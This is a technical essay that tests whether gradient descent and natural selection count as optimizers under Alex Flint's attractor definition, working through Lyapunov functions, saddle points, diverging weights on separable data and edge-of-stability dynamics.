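# Gradient descent and natural selection under the attractor definition of optimization

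## Optimization as movement towards an attractor

Engineers use gradient descent to train neural networks. A computer calculates which direction of change in each of the network's adjustable numbers would lower a measure of error, moves all the numbers slightly in those directions, and repeats. In natural selection, heritable variants that leave more offspring become more common in a population. Writers on both subjects call them optimization processes, and some arguments about AI rely on this shared term to draw conclusions about one from the other. However, the term may not mean the same thing in both cases.

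There are several grounds for doubt. *Selection vs Control*, an essay from the AI alignment literature, argues that people use "optimizer" for two different clusters of things and should separate them, but it supports the split with examples rather than a formal statement. The philosopher Samir Okasha concludes, according to a review of his work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that there is no theoretical justification for the general claim that natural selection maximizes fitness, because the models in which it does so rest on restrictive assumptions that do not always hold. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from a research group that studies the theory of agents, reports that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, though people feel that they know one when they see it.

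### Flint's definition

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defined optimization concretely enough to check against equations. He starts from a physical system and its state space, the set of all states it could be in (he calls this the configuration space). An optimizing system tends to move from any starting state within some large region, the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of states, the target set, and it keeps tending towards that set despite perturbations along the way. A perturbation is a change that something outside the system makes to its state while it is running.

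His simplest example is a ball in a valley. The basin of attraction is every place in the valley where one could put the ball, and the target set is the bottom. The system counts as optimizing because the ball still ends up at the bottom if someone moves it or knocks it sideways while it rolls. This holds only for some kinds of disturbance, since a ball reshaped into a cube stays where it is. If the valley has several hollows, the target set has several members, and a push may send the ball to a different hollow. The system still counts, because it only has to keep tending towards the set, and the member it reaches may change. Similarly, a tree that loses a branch still grows to full size, but in a different shape.

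A satellite in orbit does not meet the definition. If a nudge alters its speed, it follows a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. (Later in the essay, Flint gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a closed loop of states that a system settles into from nearby states. His earlier verdict is right for an ideal satellite, because an orbit in empty space does not draw in nearby states.) Billiard balls bouncing around a table do not meet the definition either. They eventually stop, but moving one ball while they roll changes where they all stop, and they do not tend towards any particular arrangement.

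The bottle cap example comes from Daniel Filan, who used it against definitions of optimization based only on how few states a system ends up in. A cap keeps water molecules inside a bottle, and the arrangements with all the water inside are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements, so such a definition makes the cap an optimizer. Under Flint's definition the cap is not an optimizer, because the water starts inside and stays inside. The basin of attraction is no larger than the target set, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. A reader of the essay proposed a contrasting case in which the bottle is sealed in a room and its cap lets molecules in but never out, so the stray water gradually collects inside. That system meets Flint's definition, and the only difference is that it moves from a larger set of states into a smaller one.

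Flint gives no threshold for "smaller" and treats it as a matter of degree. The universe as a whole drifts towards maximum entropy, but almost all possible states are at or near maximum entropy, so he considers it either not an optimizing system or perhaps an extremely weak one.

### Why the definition mentions no goal

The attractor definition does not refer to a goal, a plan or a preference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had defined optimization as a process that brings part of the world into a state that ranks high in an agent's preferences and was unlikely to arise by itself. That definition requires an agent. Flint objects that many systems do not divide into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. A tree grows towards its full size and recovers from a good deal of damage, even a cut through the trunk, yet no part of it is in charge. DNA does not fit that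 role, because every cell carries a copy, altering a few copies changes little, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. Natural selection does not fit it either, because it explains how trees came to exist but is not part of the plot of ground where this tree is growing. Flint makes a similar point about a person's liver. The person could not earn money without it, but he says that asking whether the liver optimizes income is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

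Flint grades optimizing systems by robustness (how many kinds of disturbance they absorb, and how large), duality (how clearly the engine is separate from what it works on), and retargetability (whether a microscopic change would produce an equally robust system with a different target). For example, a robot in the valley with instructions to get the ball to the bottom can lift the ball over barriers that would stop it rolling on its own. But the robot also adds new weaknesses, since a single altered bit in its memory might disable it, and a flipped sign in its code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead.

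The definition is useful for comparing training with evolution because it tests how a system behaves and doesn't require a stated or represented goal. In training, someone has specified a number for the computer to reduce, but nobody has done this for a population of bacteria, so a definition that required such a goal would exclude evolution from the start. Flint discusses gradient descent but not natural selection. He counts a computer running gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function as an optimizing system, and illustrates this with a short program that computes the square root of two and recovers when someone overwrites its running estimate.

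### Quantities that only fall

It can be hard to show that a system tends towards a set of states, because few equations of motion have solutions that anyone can write down. In the early 1890s, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to establish stability without solving the equation, which *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (2015) describes as the strength of his method. His method is to find a quantity that the motion can only lower.

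Write $\varphi_t(x)$ for the state that a system reaches after time $t$ if it starts in state $x$. A Lyapunov function is a function $V$ that gives each state a number, such that

$$V(\varphi_t(x)) \le V(x) \quad \text{for every state } x \text{ and every } t \ge 0,$$

with strict inequality for $t > 0$ whenever $x$ lies outside the system's limiting set. The limiting set holds the states in which the system is at rest, together with any loops or more complicated sets of states on which it can go on moving for ever. Some authors require only the first half; *A Conley-type decomposition of the strong chain recurrent set* (2017) defines the term that way. But a function with the same value everywhere meets the first half for any system whatever, so the strict inequality carries most of the content. For a system with the equation of motion $dx/dt = F(x)$ and a smooth $V$, one can check the first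 half by differentiating: $dV/dt = \nabla V(x) \cdot F(x)$ must never be positive. That calculation uses the rule of motion and never the path.

The ball shows how it works. Let $x$ be its horizontal position, $v$ its velocity, $m$ its mass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $h(x)$ the height of the valley floor. If the slopes are gentle and friction has strength $c$, then approximately

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v, \qquad m\frac{dv}{dt} = -m g\,h'(x) - c\,v.$$

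The obvious candidate for $V$ is height, since balls roll downhill. It fails, because a ball that reaches the bottom at speed climbs the other side. Total energy, $E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + m g\,h(x)$, does the job:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = v\left(-m g\,h'(x) - c\,v\right) + m g\,h'(x)\,v = -c\,v^2 \le 0.$$

The ball stops losing energy for an instant when it reverses direction on a slope, but it immediately starts moving again. Its energy therefore falls over any period of time unless the ball is at rest on a flat spot.

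To show that the ball converges, suppose it starts inside the valley with less energy than it would need to reach the rim. Its energy cannot rise, so it stays in the valley and its speed stays bounded. By LaSalle's invariance principle, a bounded path along which $V$ never rises must approach states from which the system could continue forever without lowering $V$. Here, those are the states in which the ball is at rest on flat ground. If the bottom is the only flat spot in the valley, the ball converges to it.

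A kick can raise the ball's energy without contradicting the inequality, which covers only the system's own motion. The argument never used the ball's history, so it applies again from the ball's new state after the kick. If the ball is still in the valley and has less energy than it needs to reach the rim, it returns to the same bottom. For example, a ball resting at the bottom of a valley one metre deep is certain to return after any kick that gives it a speed below about 4.4 metres per second, whatever its mass.

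A reviewer of Flint's essay used similar reasoning to conclude that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a system that stays in its basin after a push must still tend toward the attractor. This is true of pushes that change the state, but the argument does not cover changes to the rule of motion, such as a landslide that moves the bottom of the valley, unless the state space includes the shape of the ground.

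Converse theorems show that, under fairly mild conditions, an equilibrium that attracts the states around it must have a Lyapunov function. The construction in *Approximation of Lyapunov Functions from Noisy Data* (2016) gives one over the entire basin of attraction. Failing to find a Lyapunov function therefore proves little, but a proof that none exists would rule out an attracting equilibrium.

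A decreasing quantity is not enough to satisfy Flint's definition, and each step of the ball example also relied on facts about the valley. The path may be unbounded. For example, a point on a line could move according to $dx/dt = e^{-x}$, as if down a slope that flattens but never ends. The function $V = e^{-x}$ always decreases, but the point goes to infinity without approaching any state.

A bounded path need not settle on a single state either. Suppose a point in the plane circles the origin at a steady rate while its distance $r$ from the origin follows $dr/dt = r(1 - r^2)$. Then $V = (r^2 - 1)^2$ falls everywhere except at the origin and on the circle $r = 1$. A point that starts anywhere but the origin approaches this circle and keeps going round forever, so the circle is a limit cycle, unlike the satellite's orbit.

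A system with a Lyapunov function also need not have a small target set. On the billiard table, friction and collisions drain the energy until every ball stops, so energy is a Lyapunov function, but the balls can stop almost anywhere. This counts against calling the table an optimizing system only if we describe it by the balls' positions alone, because "everything at rest" is a small set once velocities are part of the state. The frictionless satellite doesn't even have a Lyapunov function, because its energy stays constant and no other quantity falls. With a little air drag, its energy does fall, and the target set consists of states in which its wreckage is on the ground.

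### Loss and fitness

For a neural network, the state is the list $\theta$ of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $L(\theta)$ is a number that measures how badly the network performs on its training data with those parameters. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter and points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent repeatedly steps in the opposite direction, $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla L(\theta_k)$, where the small number $\eta$ is the learning rate. Gradient flow is the idealization in which the steps become infinitely small and the parameters move continuously, $d\theta/dt = -\nabla L(\theta)$.

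For a population the state is the list of shares $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that its different types hold, which add up to one. The fitness $f_i$ of a type is its expected reproductive success, and mean fitness, $\bar f = \sum_i x_i f_i$, is the average over the population. The replicator equation,

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f),$$

makes a type's share grow in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the mean. A type with no members stays at zero, so the equation describes selection among types already present and leaves out mutation. It also allows $f_i$ to depend on the shares themselves. No derivative of anything appears on its right-hand side, and whether the motion nevertheless runs uphill on some function depends on what the $f_i$ are.

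### Objections to the definition

When the essay appeared, the readers who responded to Flint objected most strongly to the target set. A state is either in the set or not, and some purposes seem to have no such set. One commenter gave the example of trying to travel as fast as possible, where a higher speed is always better and no state is the destination. He suggested replacing the set with a utility function, a graded ranking of states, and asking whether the system robustly moves up the ranking. Flint conceded that his definition cannot handle goals with no final state. One of his own examples, a person working to raise a bank balance that has no upper limit, fits the definition poorly for this reason. But he thought a utility function would make the definition too broad, since one could find a ranking that any given system moves up. The commenter replied that only a constant ranking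 would fit a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. Flint accepted this and became more open to the proposal, provided somebody could find a measure of the degree of optimization that gives a constant ranking a score of zero.

Dynamical systems theory supports much of Flint's worry. A theorem by Charles Conley, which *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) applies to the dynamics of games, divides the states of any continuous flow on a compact space (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its edges) into two kinds. Some states are chain recurrent, meaning that one can return to them by following the motion for long stretches, with occasional jumps as small as one likes. At all the others, some continuous function strictly decreases along the motion. A graded quantity is therefore nearly always available. It is worthless only when every state is recurrent, as with the ideal satellite,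 where each orbit returns to its starting point. Knowing that a system climbs some ranking therefore reveals little about the system, and one has to ask which ranking it is.

A similar objection applies to target sets. *Defining optimization* notes that one could pick any outcome and declare that the system was optimizing for it. The definition answers this objection better, because an outcome reached once counts as a target only if other starting states also lead to it and the system returns to it after being perturbed, which most systems do not do.

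Another commenter objected that the definition requires a process in time. A program can minimize a bowl-shaped function by differentiating it symbolically and solving for the point where the slope is zero. It does this without passing through a sequence of improving states, yet it seems odd to deny that this is optimization. Flint called the case fascinating but asked why the dependence on time should count as an objection. The commenter replied that an optimization problem is ordinarily stated without reference to time, as finding the $x$ that makes $f(x)$ largest, so it would be surprising if time turned out to be essential. The definition is therefore probably too narrow to cover everything that people call optimization. This isn't a problem for gradient descent and natural selection, since both proceed through a series of states. Time does raise a different problem for them, because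 any closed system eventually runs down. Flint's remedy is to assume an outside source of power or to ask only about behaviour up to some time $T$.

The reviewer who found the perturbation clause redundant had a more serious complaint, that the definition leaves out learning. On this view, an agent can steer any of a large class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, the reviewer argued, a theory of dangerous optimization would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for quite different remedies from AI. Flint had already conceded much of this. When a commenter asked whether a black hole turns its galaxy into an optimizing system, he said yes, and added that his definition was not yet a good account of agency. *Defining optimization* also accepts that attractors are optimizers, though boring ones, and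 treats agents as the more interesting class. A process can therefore satisfy the definition without being clever or producing anything clever.

### Three questions for each process

Flint's definition and Lyapunov's method together suggest three questions about each form of gradient descent and natural selection.

1. Does some function of the state always fall until the process reaches its limiting set?
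2. Is that function the loss, or the fitness, that people name when they say what the process optimizes?
3. After a push, does the process return to the same target set?

People expect fitness to rise, so the natural candidate for a decreasing function under selection is the negative of mean fitness. Given Conley's theorem, knowing that a decreasing function exists is informative only if someone can also write the function down and say how large the limiting set is.

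Whether a system is an optimizer is a separate question from whether people name the right quantity when they describe it. People say the ball goes downhill, which describes its height, but the quantity that always falls is its energy. Something similar may hold for evolution. One reader of Flint's essay argued that natural selection is an optimizing system whose target set is the arrangements in which the kinds and numbers of living things stay roughly stable. That description includes neither fitness nor intelligence. If it were right, evolution would be an optimizer, but this would not support the claim that it maximizes fitness.

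A system that settles down may not return to the same state after a push. Billiard balls lose energy until they stop, but a nudge on the way leaves them in a different arrangement. The test is whether the system, after a change to its state, returns to the same set of states, which may have many members. A change in the surroundings that alters the loss or the fitnesses also changes the rule of motion, and the old target may no longer exist.

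## Gradient flow on a fixed loss

Gradient flow is the easiest case to test, because the loss is itself a Lyapunov function and the proof takes two lines. By the chain rule, the loss changes at a rate equal to its gradient multiplied by the velocity of the parameters. In gradient flow that velocity is minus the gradient, so

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \nabla L(\theta)\cdot\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta)\cdot\nabla L(\theta) = -\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2 \le 0.$$

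The right-hand side is zero only where every component of the gradient is zero. Such a state is a stationary point, and parameters that start there stay there. The loss falls from any other state. The parameters can never return to a state they have left, because the loss would have to rise back to its old value, so gradient flow has no limit cycles. It is also accurate to say that training goes downhill on the loss, because gradient flow, unlike a rolling ball, has no momentum.

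The proof assumes continuous time, an exact gradient and a fixed loss. A finite step can overshoot a minimum and end at a higher loss, and a gradient computed from a random batch of data is the gradient of a slightly different function. If the loss function changes during training, $dL/dt$ gains a second term, $\partial L/\partial t$, which may be positive and outweigh the first.

### The square root of two

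Flint's program for finding the square root of two descends the function $L(x) = (x^2-2)^2$, whose slope is $4x(x^2-2)$. In continuous time its estimate $x$ follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 4x\,(2 - x^2).$$

This equation has an exact solution. Writing $u = x^2$ turns it into $du/dt = 8u(2-u)$, the logistic equation for growth towards a ceiling of 2. For a starting value $x_0$ other than zero,

$$x(t) = \pm\sqrt{\frac{2}{1 + \left(2/x_0^2 - 1\right)e^{-16t}}},$$

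with the same sign as $x_0$. The exponential dies away, so every positive start reaches $+\sqrt2$ and every negative start reaches $-\sqrt2$. A start at exactly zero stays at zero, where the slope vanishes because $L$ has a local maximum. This rest point is unstable: near it $dx/dt \approx 8x$, so the smallest displacement grows exponentially.

*The ground of optimization* allows the first estimate to be "any number whatsoever" and names a single target, the square root of two. That is wrong for half of the number line. A negative first guess leads to $-\sqrt2$, and from zero the program stops immediately and returns zero, because it exits when the slope is close to nothing. (Its finite steps also send very large guesses off towards infinity, which is a separate problem.)

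The claim needs a better target set, and there are two reasonable choices. If the target is $+\sqrt2$ alone, the basin of attraction is the positive numbers. The program then recovers from any change that leaves its estimate positive, but overwriting 1.3 with −0.1 takes it out of the basin. If the target set is $\{-\sqrt2, +\sqrt2\}$, the basin is every number except zero, so the program recovers from almost any overwriting, although the answer may change sign. Flint's definition permits this, as it does for the valley with several hollows. Adding zero to the set would make the claim true of every starting point, but the target would then include a state that the system leaves after any perturbation, however small.

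### Stationary points that are not minima

One summary of Flint's essay gives the target set for gradient descent on a neural network as all the local minima of the loss, the states with no lower loss nearby. But the falling loss shows only that if the parameters settle, they settle at a stationary point. That point could be a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the function $f(x,y) = \tfrac12x^2 + \tfrac14y^4 - \tfrac12y^2$, which has minima at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ and a saddle at the origin. Gradient flow on it obeys $dx/dt = -x$ and $dy/dt = y - y^3$. A trajectory that starts on the $x$-axis stays on it and converges to the saddle. Any other trajectory converges to one of the minima. The axis has zero area, so a starting point chosen at random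 misses it with probability one.

They proved that this holds in general for strict saddles, which are stationary points where the loss curves downward in at least one direction. Gradient descent with small fixed steps from a random start has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle. Near the saddle, a deviation in a downward-curving direction grows with every step, so the only states that stay nearby forever lie on a surface that has fewer dimensions than the whole space and therefore zero volume. Any path that converges to the saddle must eventually lie on this surface, so tracing the surface backwards step by step finds every starting point that leads to the saddle. With small enough steps, the update is smooth and reversible, so each backward trace also has zero volume, and so does the union of all of them. The same reasoning applies to gradient flow, which is reversible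 without any condition on step size.

The original theorem ruled out convergence to a set of saddles only if the set was countable, as a set of isolated points is. Networks may not meet this condition, because their symmetries can produce curves of stationary points. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) removed the condition and mentions that a version of the proof had already appeared for replicator dynamics. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extended the result to several related algorithms. It includes local maxima among strict saddles, so the rest point at zero in the square-root example counts as a strict saddle.

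The word "strict" matters, as the function $f(x) = x^3$ shows. It has a stationary point at zero that is not a minimum, and its second derivative there is also zero. Under gradient flow, $dx/dt = -3x^2$, and every positive start converges to zero, so half of all starts end at a point that is not a minimum. Lee and colleagues accept that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case, because nobody knows a fast algorithm even for checking whether the origin is a local minimum of certain fourth-degree polynomials.

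### Many minima, and convergence to one of them

A network's loss usually has many minima. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so each minimum has copies elsewhere in parameter space. When the network has more parameters than the data can determine, minima can also form continuous curves and surfaces.

The loss $L(a,b) = (a+b-1)^2$ has a line of minima, $a+b=1$. Under gradient flow, both parameters change at the same rate, $-2(a+b-1)$, so $a-b$ stays constant and the flow cannot undo a push that changes it. Starting from the origin, the flow converges to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, the point on the line closest to the origin. Adding 1 to $a$ and subtracting 1 from $b$ then moves the parameters to $(\tfrac32,-\tfrac12)$, which is also on the line, and they stay there. The system therefore meets Flint's definition if the target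 set is the whole line, but not if it is a single point on the line.

The parameters can even approach a set of minima without converging to any one of them. *Lojasiewicz inequalities and applications* (2014) describes smooth functions in the plane whose gradient-flow paths spiral forever around a flat region. The loss keeps falling and the path keeps getting closer to the region's edge, but the path has infinite length and no single limit.

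The Polish mathematician Stanisław Łojasiewicz found a condition that excludes such spirals. Near a stationary point $\theta^*$, he required that

$$|L(\theta) - L(\theta^*)|^{a} \le C\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|$$

for some constants $C > 0$ and $\tfrac12 \le a < 1$. In words, the slope may not become too gentle while there is still some way to descend. Let $h = L(\theta) - L(\theta^*)$ be the height still to lose. While $h$ is positive, gradient flow gives

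$$\frac{d}{dt}\,h^{1-a} = -(1-a)\,h^{-a}\,\|\nabla L\|^2 \le -\frac{1-a}{C}\,\|\nabla L\|.$$

Since $\|\nabla L\|$ is the speed of the parameters, integrating over time shows that the remaining path length is at most $\frac{C}{1-a}\,h^{1-a}$. A path that comes close enough to $\theta^*$ therefore cannot move far from it, and converges to a single point.

Łojasiewicz proved that his inequality holds for every analytic function, meaning one that equals a power series around each point. Networks with smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent have analytic losses if the loss formula is itself analytic. Networks built from functions with a kink do not, although later work extends the inequality to many of them. The inequality implies that the limit set of a path is either a single stationary point or, when the path runs off to infinity, empty (*On the family of trajectories of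 an analytic gradient flow*, 2019). *SAD Neural Networks* (2025) notes that convergence theorems for neural networks often exclude the second case by assuming that the parameters stay bounded. This assumption fails for one of the most common losses in machine learning.

### Weights that grow for ever

Suppose that a model has to sort examples into two classes. It multiplies each example's features by a list of weights $w$, adds the results and reads the class from the sign of the total. To simplify the notation, flip the sign of every example in the negative class, so that the model gets example $x_n$ right whenever $w \cdot x_n > 0$. The logistic loss is

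$$L(w) = \sum_n \log\left(1 + e^{-w\cdot x_n}\right).$$

The data are separable if some weights $w_*$ classify every example correctly. Doubling $w_*$ changes none of the model's predictions but lowers the loss, because each $w_* \cdot x_n$ gets larger. Repeated doubling therefore brings the loss as close to zero as one likes, but no finite weights make it exactly zero.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this loss has no stationary point. The dot product of $w_*$ with the gradient is a sum with one term per example. Each term is the slope of the logistic curve, which is negative, times $w_* \cdot x_n$, which is positive. The sum is therefore negative for every $w$, so the gradient is never zero. Gradient descent with small enough steps drives the loss to zero and the length of the weights to infinity, and so does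 gradient flow.

A single example with $x = 1$ shows the rates. If one replaces the logistic loss with $e^{-w}$, which it closely resembles for large $w$, gradient flow becomes $dw/dt = e^{-w}$, the slope that flattens but never ends. Its solution is

$$w(t) = \log\left(t + e^{w_0}\right), \qquad L = \frac{1}{t + e^{w_0}}.$$

The loss falls as $1/t$ and the weight grows as $\log t$. Soudry and colleagues proved the same rates for any separable dataset.

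The loss falls from every state, so it is a strict Lyapunov function. But the flow has no attracting point, because an attracting point would have to be stationary, and the loss would not fall from a stationary point.

The growth also appears in larger models. Soudry and colleagues trained an image-classifying convolutional network on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They used random batches and momentum, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but does not test it directly. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the data, the length of the last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5, while the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The error rate on images held back from training fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Larger weights make a model more confident, so each remaining mistake adds more to the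 loss. The proof guarantees that the loss will fall on the training data but not on new data, where it can rise throughout.

Weights can also diverge when a network learns to predict numbers instead of classes. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes long channels in which two neurons become nearly identical while their output weights go to plus and minus infinity. The difference between two almost equal functions, multiplied by a huge number, approximates a derivative that no finite setting of the two neurons computes exactly. Gradient flow entered these channels with high probability in various tasks. The loss falls so slowly along them that they look like ordinary flat minima without careful inspection.

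### Targets other than a point

Soudry and colleagues proved that, on separable data, the direction of the weights, $w/\|w\|$, converges even as the weights grow. Its limit is the direction of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of either class. Each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with $w \cdot x_n$, so the examples closest to the boundary come to dominate. The weights therefore grow mainly in directions that increase the distance between those examples and the boundary. The direction converges to the same limit from any starting point, even though the loss has no term for the margin.

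The target set can therefore be all weights whose direction is within, say, one degree of the maximum-margin direction. This set is unbounded, but with many features it contains only a tiny fraction of the possible directions. Every path ends up inside it, even after a perturbation. For example, suppose someone shifts the weights at right angles to every training example. Because the gradient is a combination of the examples, it never undoes the shift. But the weights keep growing, so the fixed shift affects their direction less and less.

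The return is very slow. For almost all datasets, the gap between the current direction and the final one shrinks like $1/\log t$, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. A push late in training can take even longer to undo, because by then the gradient is tiny wherever the model classifies every example by a wide margin. The final direction also depends on details of the loss that aren't part of the Lyapunov argument. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) found that losses whose tails fall off more slowly, such as a power of $1/u$ instead of $e^{-u}$, need not lead to the maximum-margin direction.

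A simpler target is a loss level, the set of all weights with $L(w) \le \varepsilon$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$. On separable data, gradient flow enters this set from every start and cannot leave, since the loss never rises. If a push moves the weights out, the flow brings them back. It is less clear whether the set is small. In the one-example case it is a half-line. In general, far from the origin, it covers nearly all of the directions that classify every example correctly, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Those directions are a tiny fraction of the total if the examples are numerous and varied, but a large fraction if there are only a few. If the loss has poor local minima, the flow may not reach the level from some starts, and the basin of attraction is then smaller than the whole space.

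Engineers often avoid the divergence by adding a penalty on large weights, $\lambda\|w\|^2$, to the loss. For any $\lambda > 0$, the penalized logistic loss has exactly one stationary point, its minimum, and gradient flow converges to it from every starting point. Soudry and colleagues cite an earlier result that, as $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the direction of this minimum approaches that of the maximum-margin separator. The minimum's distance from the origin grows without limit, so no attracting point remains when the penalty is zero.

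## Gradient descent with finite steps and random batches

Engineers train networks with finite steps and usually use random batches on large datasets, so the proof for gradient flow no longer guarantees that the loss falls.

### The descent lemma

The size of a safe step depends on curvature. The Hessian of the loss is the matrix of its second derivatives, and its largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, is the curvature in the most strongly curved direction. Suppose the sharpness is at most $S$ everywhere between the start and end of a step. The slope alone would lower the loss by $\eta\|\nabla L\|^2$, and by Taylor's theorem the curvature can take back at most $\tfrac12\eta^2 S\|\nabla L\|^2$. Therefore

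$$L(\theta_{k+1}) \le L(\theta_k) - \eta\left(1 - \frac{\eta S}{2}\right)\|\nabla L(\theta_k)\|^2.$$

This is the descent lemma, which *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) gives as the basis of the classical convergence guarantees. If $S$ is below $2/\eta$, the bracket is positive, and the loss falls on every step that does not start at a stationary point. The loss is then a strict Lyapunov function, as it is for gradient flow.

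For the quadratic loss $L = \tfrac12 Sx^2$, the threshold is exactly $2/\eta$. Each step multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta S$, so if $S$ exceeds $2/\eta$, the multiplier is below $-1$ and each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last.

On other functions the condition can be stricter than necessary. With a learning rate of 0.001, a step on the square-root function $(x^2-2)^2$ takes $x$ to $x\,(1.008 - 0.004x^2)$. The multiplier reaches $-1$ when $x^2 = 502$, so starts beyond about ±22.4 diverge. Starting at 23, the estimate goes to −25.5, then 40.5, then −225. From any closer start, the loss falls on every step until the estimate stops changing, even though the sharpness, $12x^2-8$, is above $2/\eta = 2000$ whenever $|x|$ is greater than about 12.9.

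Finite steps also mix the two basins of attraction, which gradient flow separates at zero. Starting points beyond about ±15.9 change sign on the first step. A start at 20 jumps to −11.8 and ends at $-\sqrt2$, while a start at 22 jumps to −20.4, then back to 13.5, and ends at $+\sqrt2$. The basins of the two roots therefore alternate in bands that get thinner towards ±22.4. If the target set contains both roots, the bands make no difference, and the basin contains almost every starting point within ±22.4.

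### The edge of stability

Jeremy Cohen and others reported in 2021 that neural networks usually train successfully without a learning rate small enough to keep $2/\eta$ above the sharpness. When they trained networks on the full dataset at every step, the sharpness rose to $2/\eta$, whatever learning rate they had chosen, and then hovered there. They called this regime the edge of stability.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, follow one such run in detail. They trained a Vision Transformer, a type of network that classifies images, on part of CIFAR10 with a learning rate of 0.01. The threshold was therefore 200, and the sharpness reached it near step 2,900. A cycle then began:

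1. The sharpness rises above 200.
2. The parameters start to overshoot along the most curved direction. They land on alternate sides of a valley in the loss, further out each time.
3. The oscillation becomes so large that the loss goes up.
4. The sharpness drops quickly to below 200.
5. The oscillation shrinks, and the sharpness starts to rise again.

The loss rose and fell within these cycles but decreased over the run as a whole. Nobody has fully explained why the sharpness tends to rise in the first place. Its sudden drop has an explanation, which Alex Damian and two colleagues published in 2023. Let $\bar\theta$ be the centre of the oscillation, $u$ the most curved direction and $x$ the current displacement along it. Then

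$$\nabla L(\bar\theta + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar\theta) + x\,S\,u + \tfrac12 x^2\,\nabla S(\bar\theta).$$

The middle term changes sign with $x$, so it produces the bouncing and roughly cancels over two steps. The last term depends on $x^2$ and pushes in the same direction on both sides of the valley. It amounts to gradient descent on the sharpness, with an effective learning rate of $\tfrac12\eta x^2$. A large oscillation therefore moves the parameters towards a flatter part of the valley, where the oscillation shrinks.

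So the loss is no longer a Lyapunov function. It can even rise on every step, as a variant of an example in *Rod Flow* shows. Take $L(w) = 105w^2 - 250w^4$, which has a minimum at zero with sharpness 210, and use a learning rate of 0.01. Each update multiplies $w$ by $-1.1 + 10w^2$. If $w$ starts very near the minimum, it moves outwards, the loss rises on every step, and $w$ approaches a loop in which it alternates between 0.1 and −0.1. The loop attracts nearby states, so there is still a small target set, but near the minimum the negative of the loss always falls, rather than the loss itself.

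### The central flow

Cohen and colleagues looked for order in the average position of the parameters instead of their individual steps. Averaging the gradient over the oscillation removes the middle term and leaves

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(\theta) + \tfrac12\sigma^2\,\nabla S(\theta)\right],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$. They call this the central flow. To find $\sigma^2$, they assume what the experiments show, that the sharpness does not stay above $2/\eta$. Below the threshold $\sigma^2$ is zero, and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. At the threshold, if gradient flow would raise the sharpness further, $\sigma^2$ takes the one value that holds it constant,

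$$\sigma^2 = -\frac{2\,\nabla S\cdot\nabla L}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

Substituting this value removes from $\nabla L$ its component along $\nabla S$. The parameters then slide along the boundary of the region where the sharpness is at most $2/\eta$. If $P\nabla L$ is the part of the gradient that remains, the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\eta\,\nabla L\cdot P\nabla L = -\eta\,\|P\nabla L\|^2 \le 0.$$

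The loss along the central flow therefore never rises, though it falls more slowly than it would under gradient flow. Cohen and colleagues proved the same for any number of oscillating directions. The Vision Transformer had two such directions from about step 3,600, and later had three.

The recorded loss is higher than the loss at the average parameters, $L(\theta)$, because the parameters are on the walls of the valley while their average is near its floor. A displacement $x$ in a direction with curvature $2/\eta$ adds $x^2/\eta$ to the loss, so the average recorded loss is about $L(\theta) + \sigma^2/\eta$, where $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$. $L(\theta)$ always falls, but $\sigma^2/\eta$ can rise.

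The states in which the central flow comes to rest include some where the gradient of the loss is not zero. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, gives a two-parameter example,

$$L(x,y) = \tfrac12(y+x)\,x^2 - \varepsilon\,(x+y),$$

with $\varepsilon$ small. It describes a valley that runs along the $y$-axis, slopes gently downwards as $y$ increases, and has curvature $y$ across it, so it gets narrower on the way down. Gradient flow slides along it for ever, and the loss falls without limit. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.3 advances only to about $y = 6.7$, which is $2/\eta$, and stays there, bouncing from side to side. The derivative of the loss with respect to $y$ is $\tfrac12x^2 - \varepsilon$, so $y$ stops drifting once $x^2$ averages $2\varepsilon$. The learning rate therefore helps to determine the target set. A smaller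 one would have let the parameters go further and reach a lower loss.

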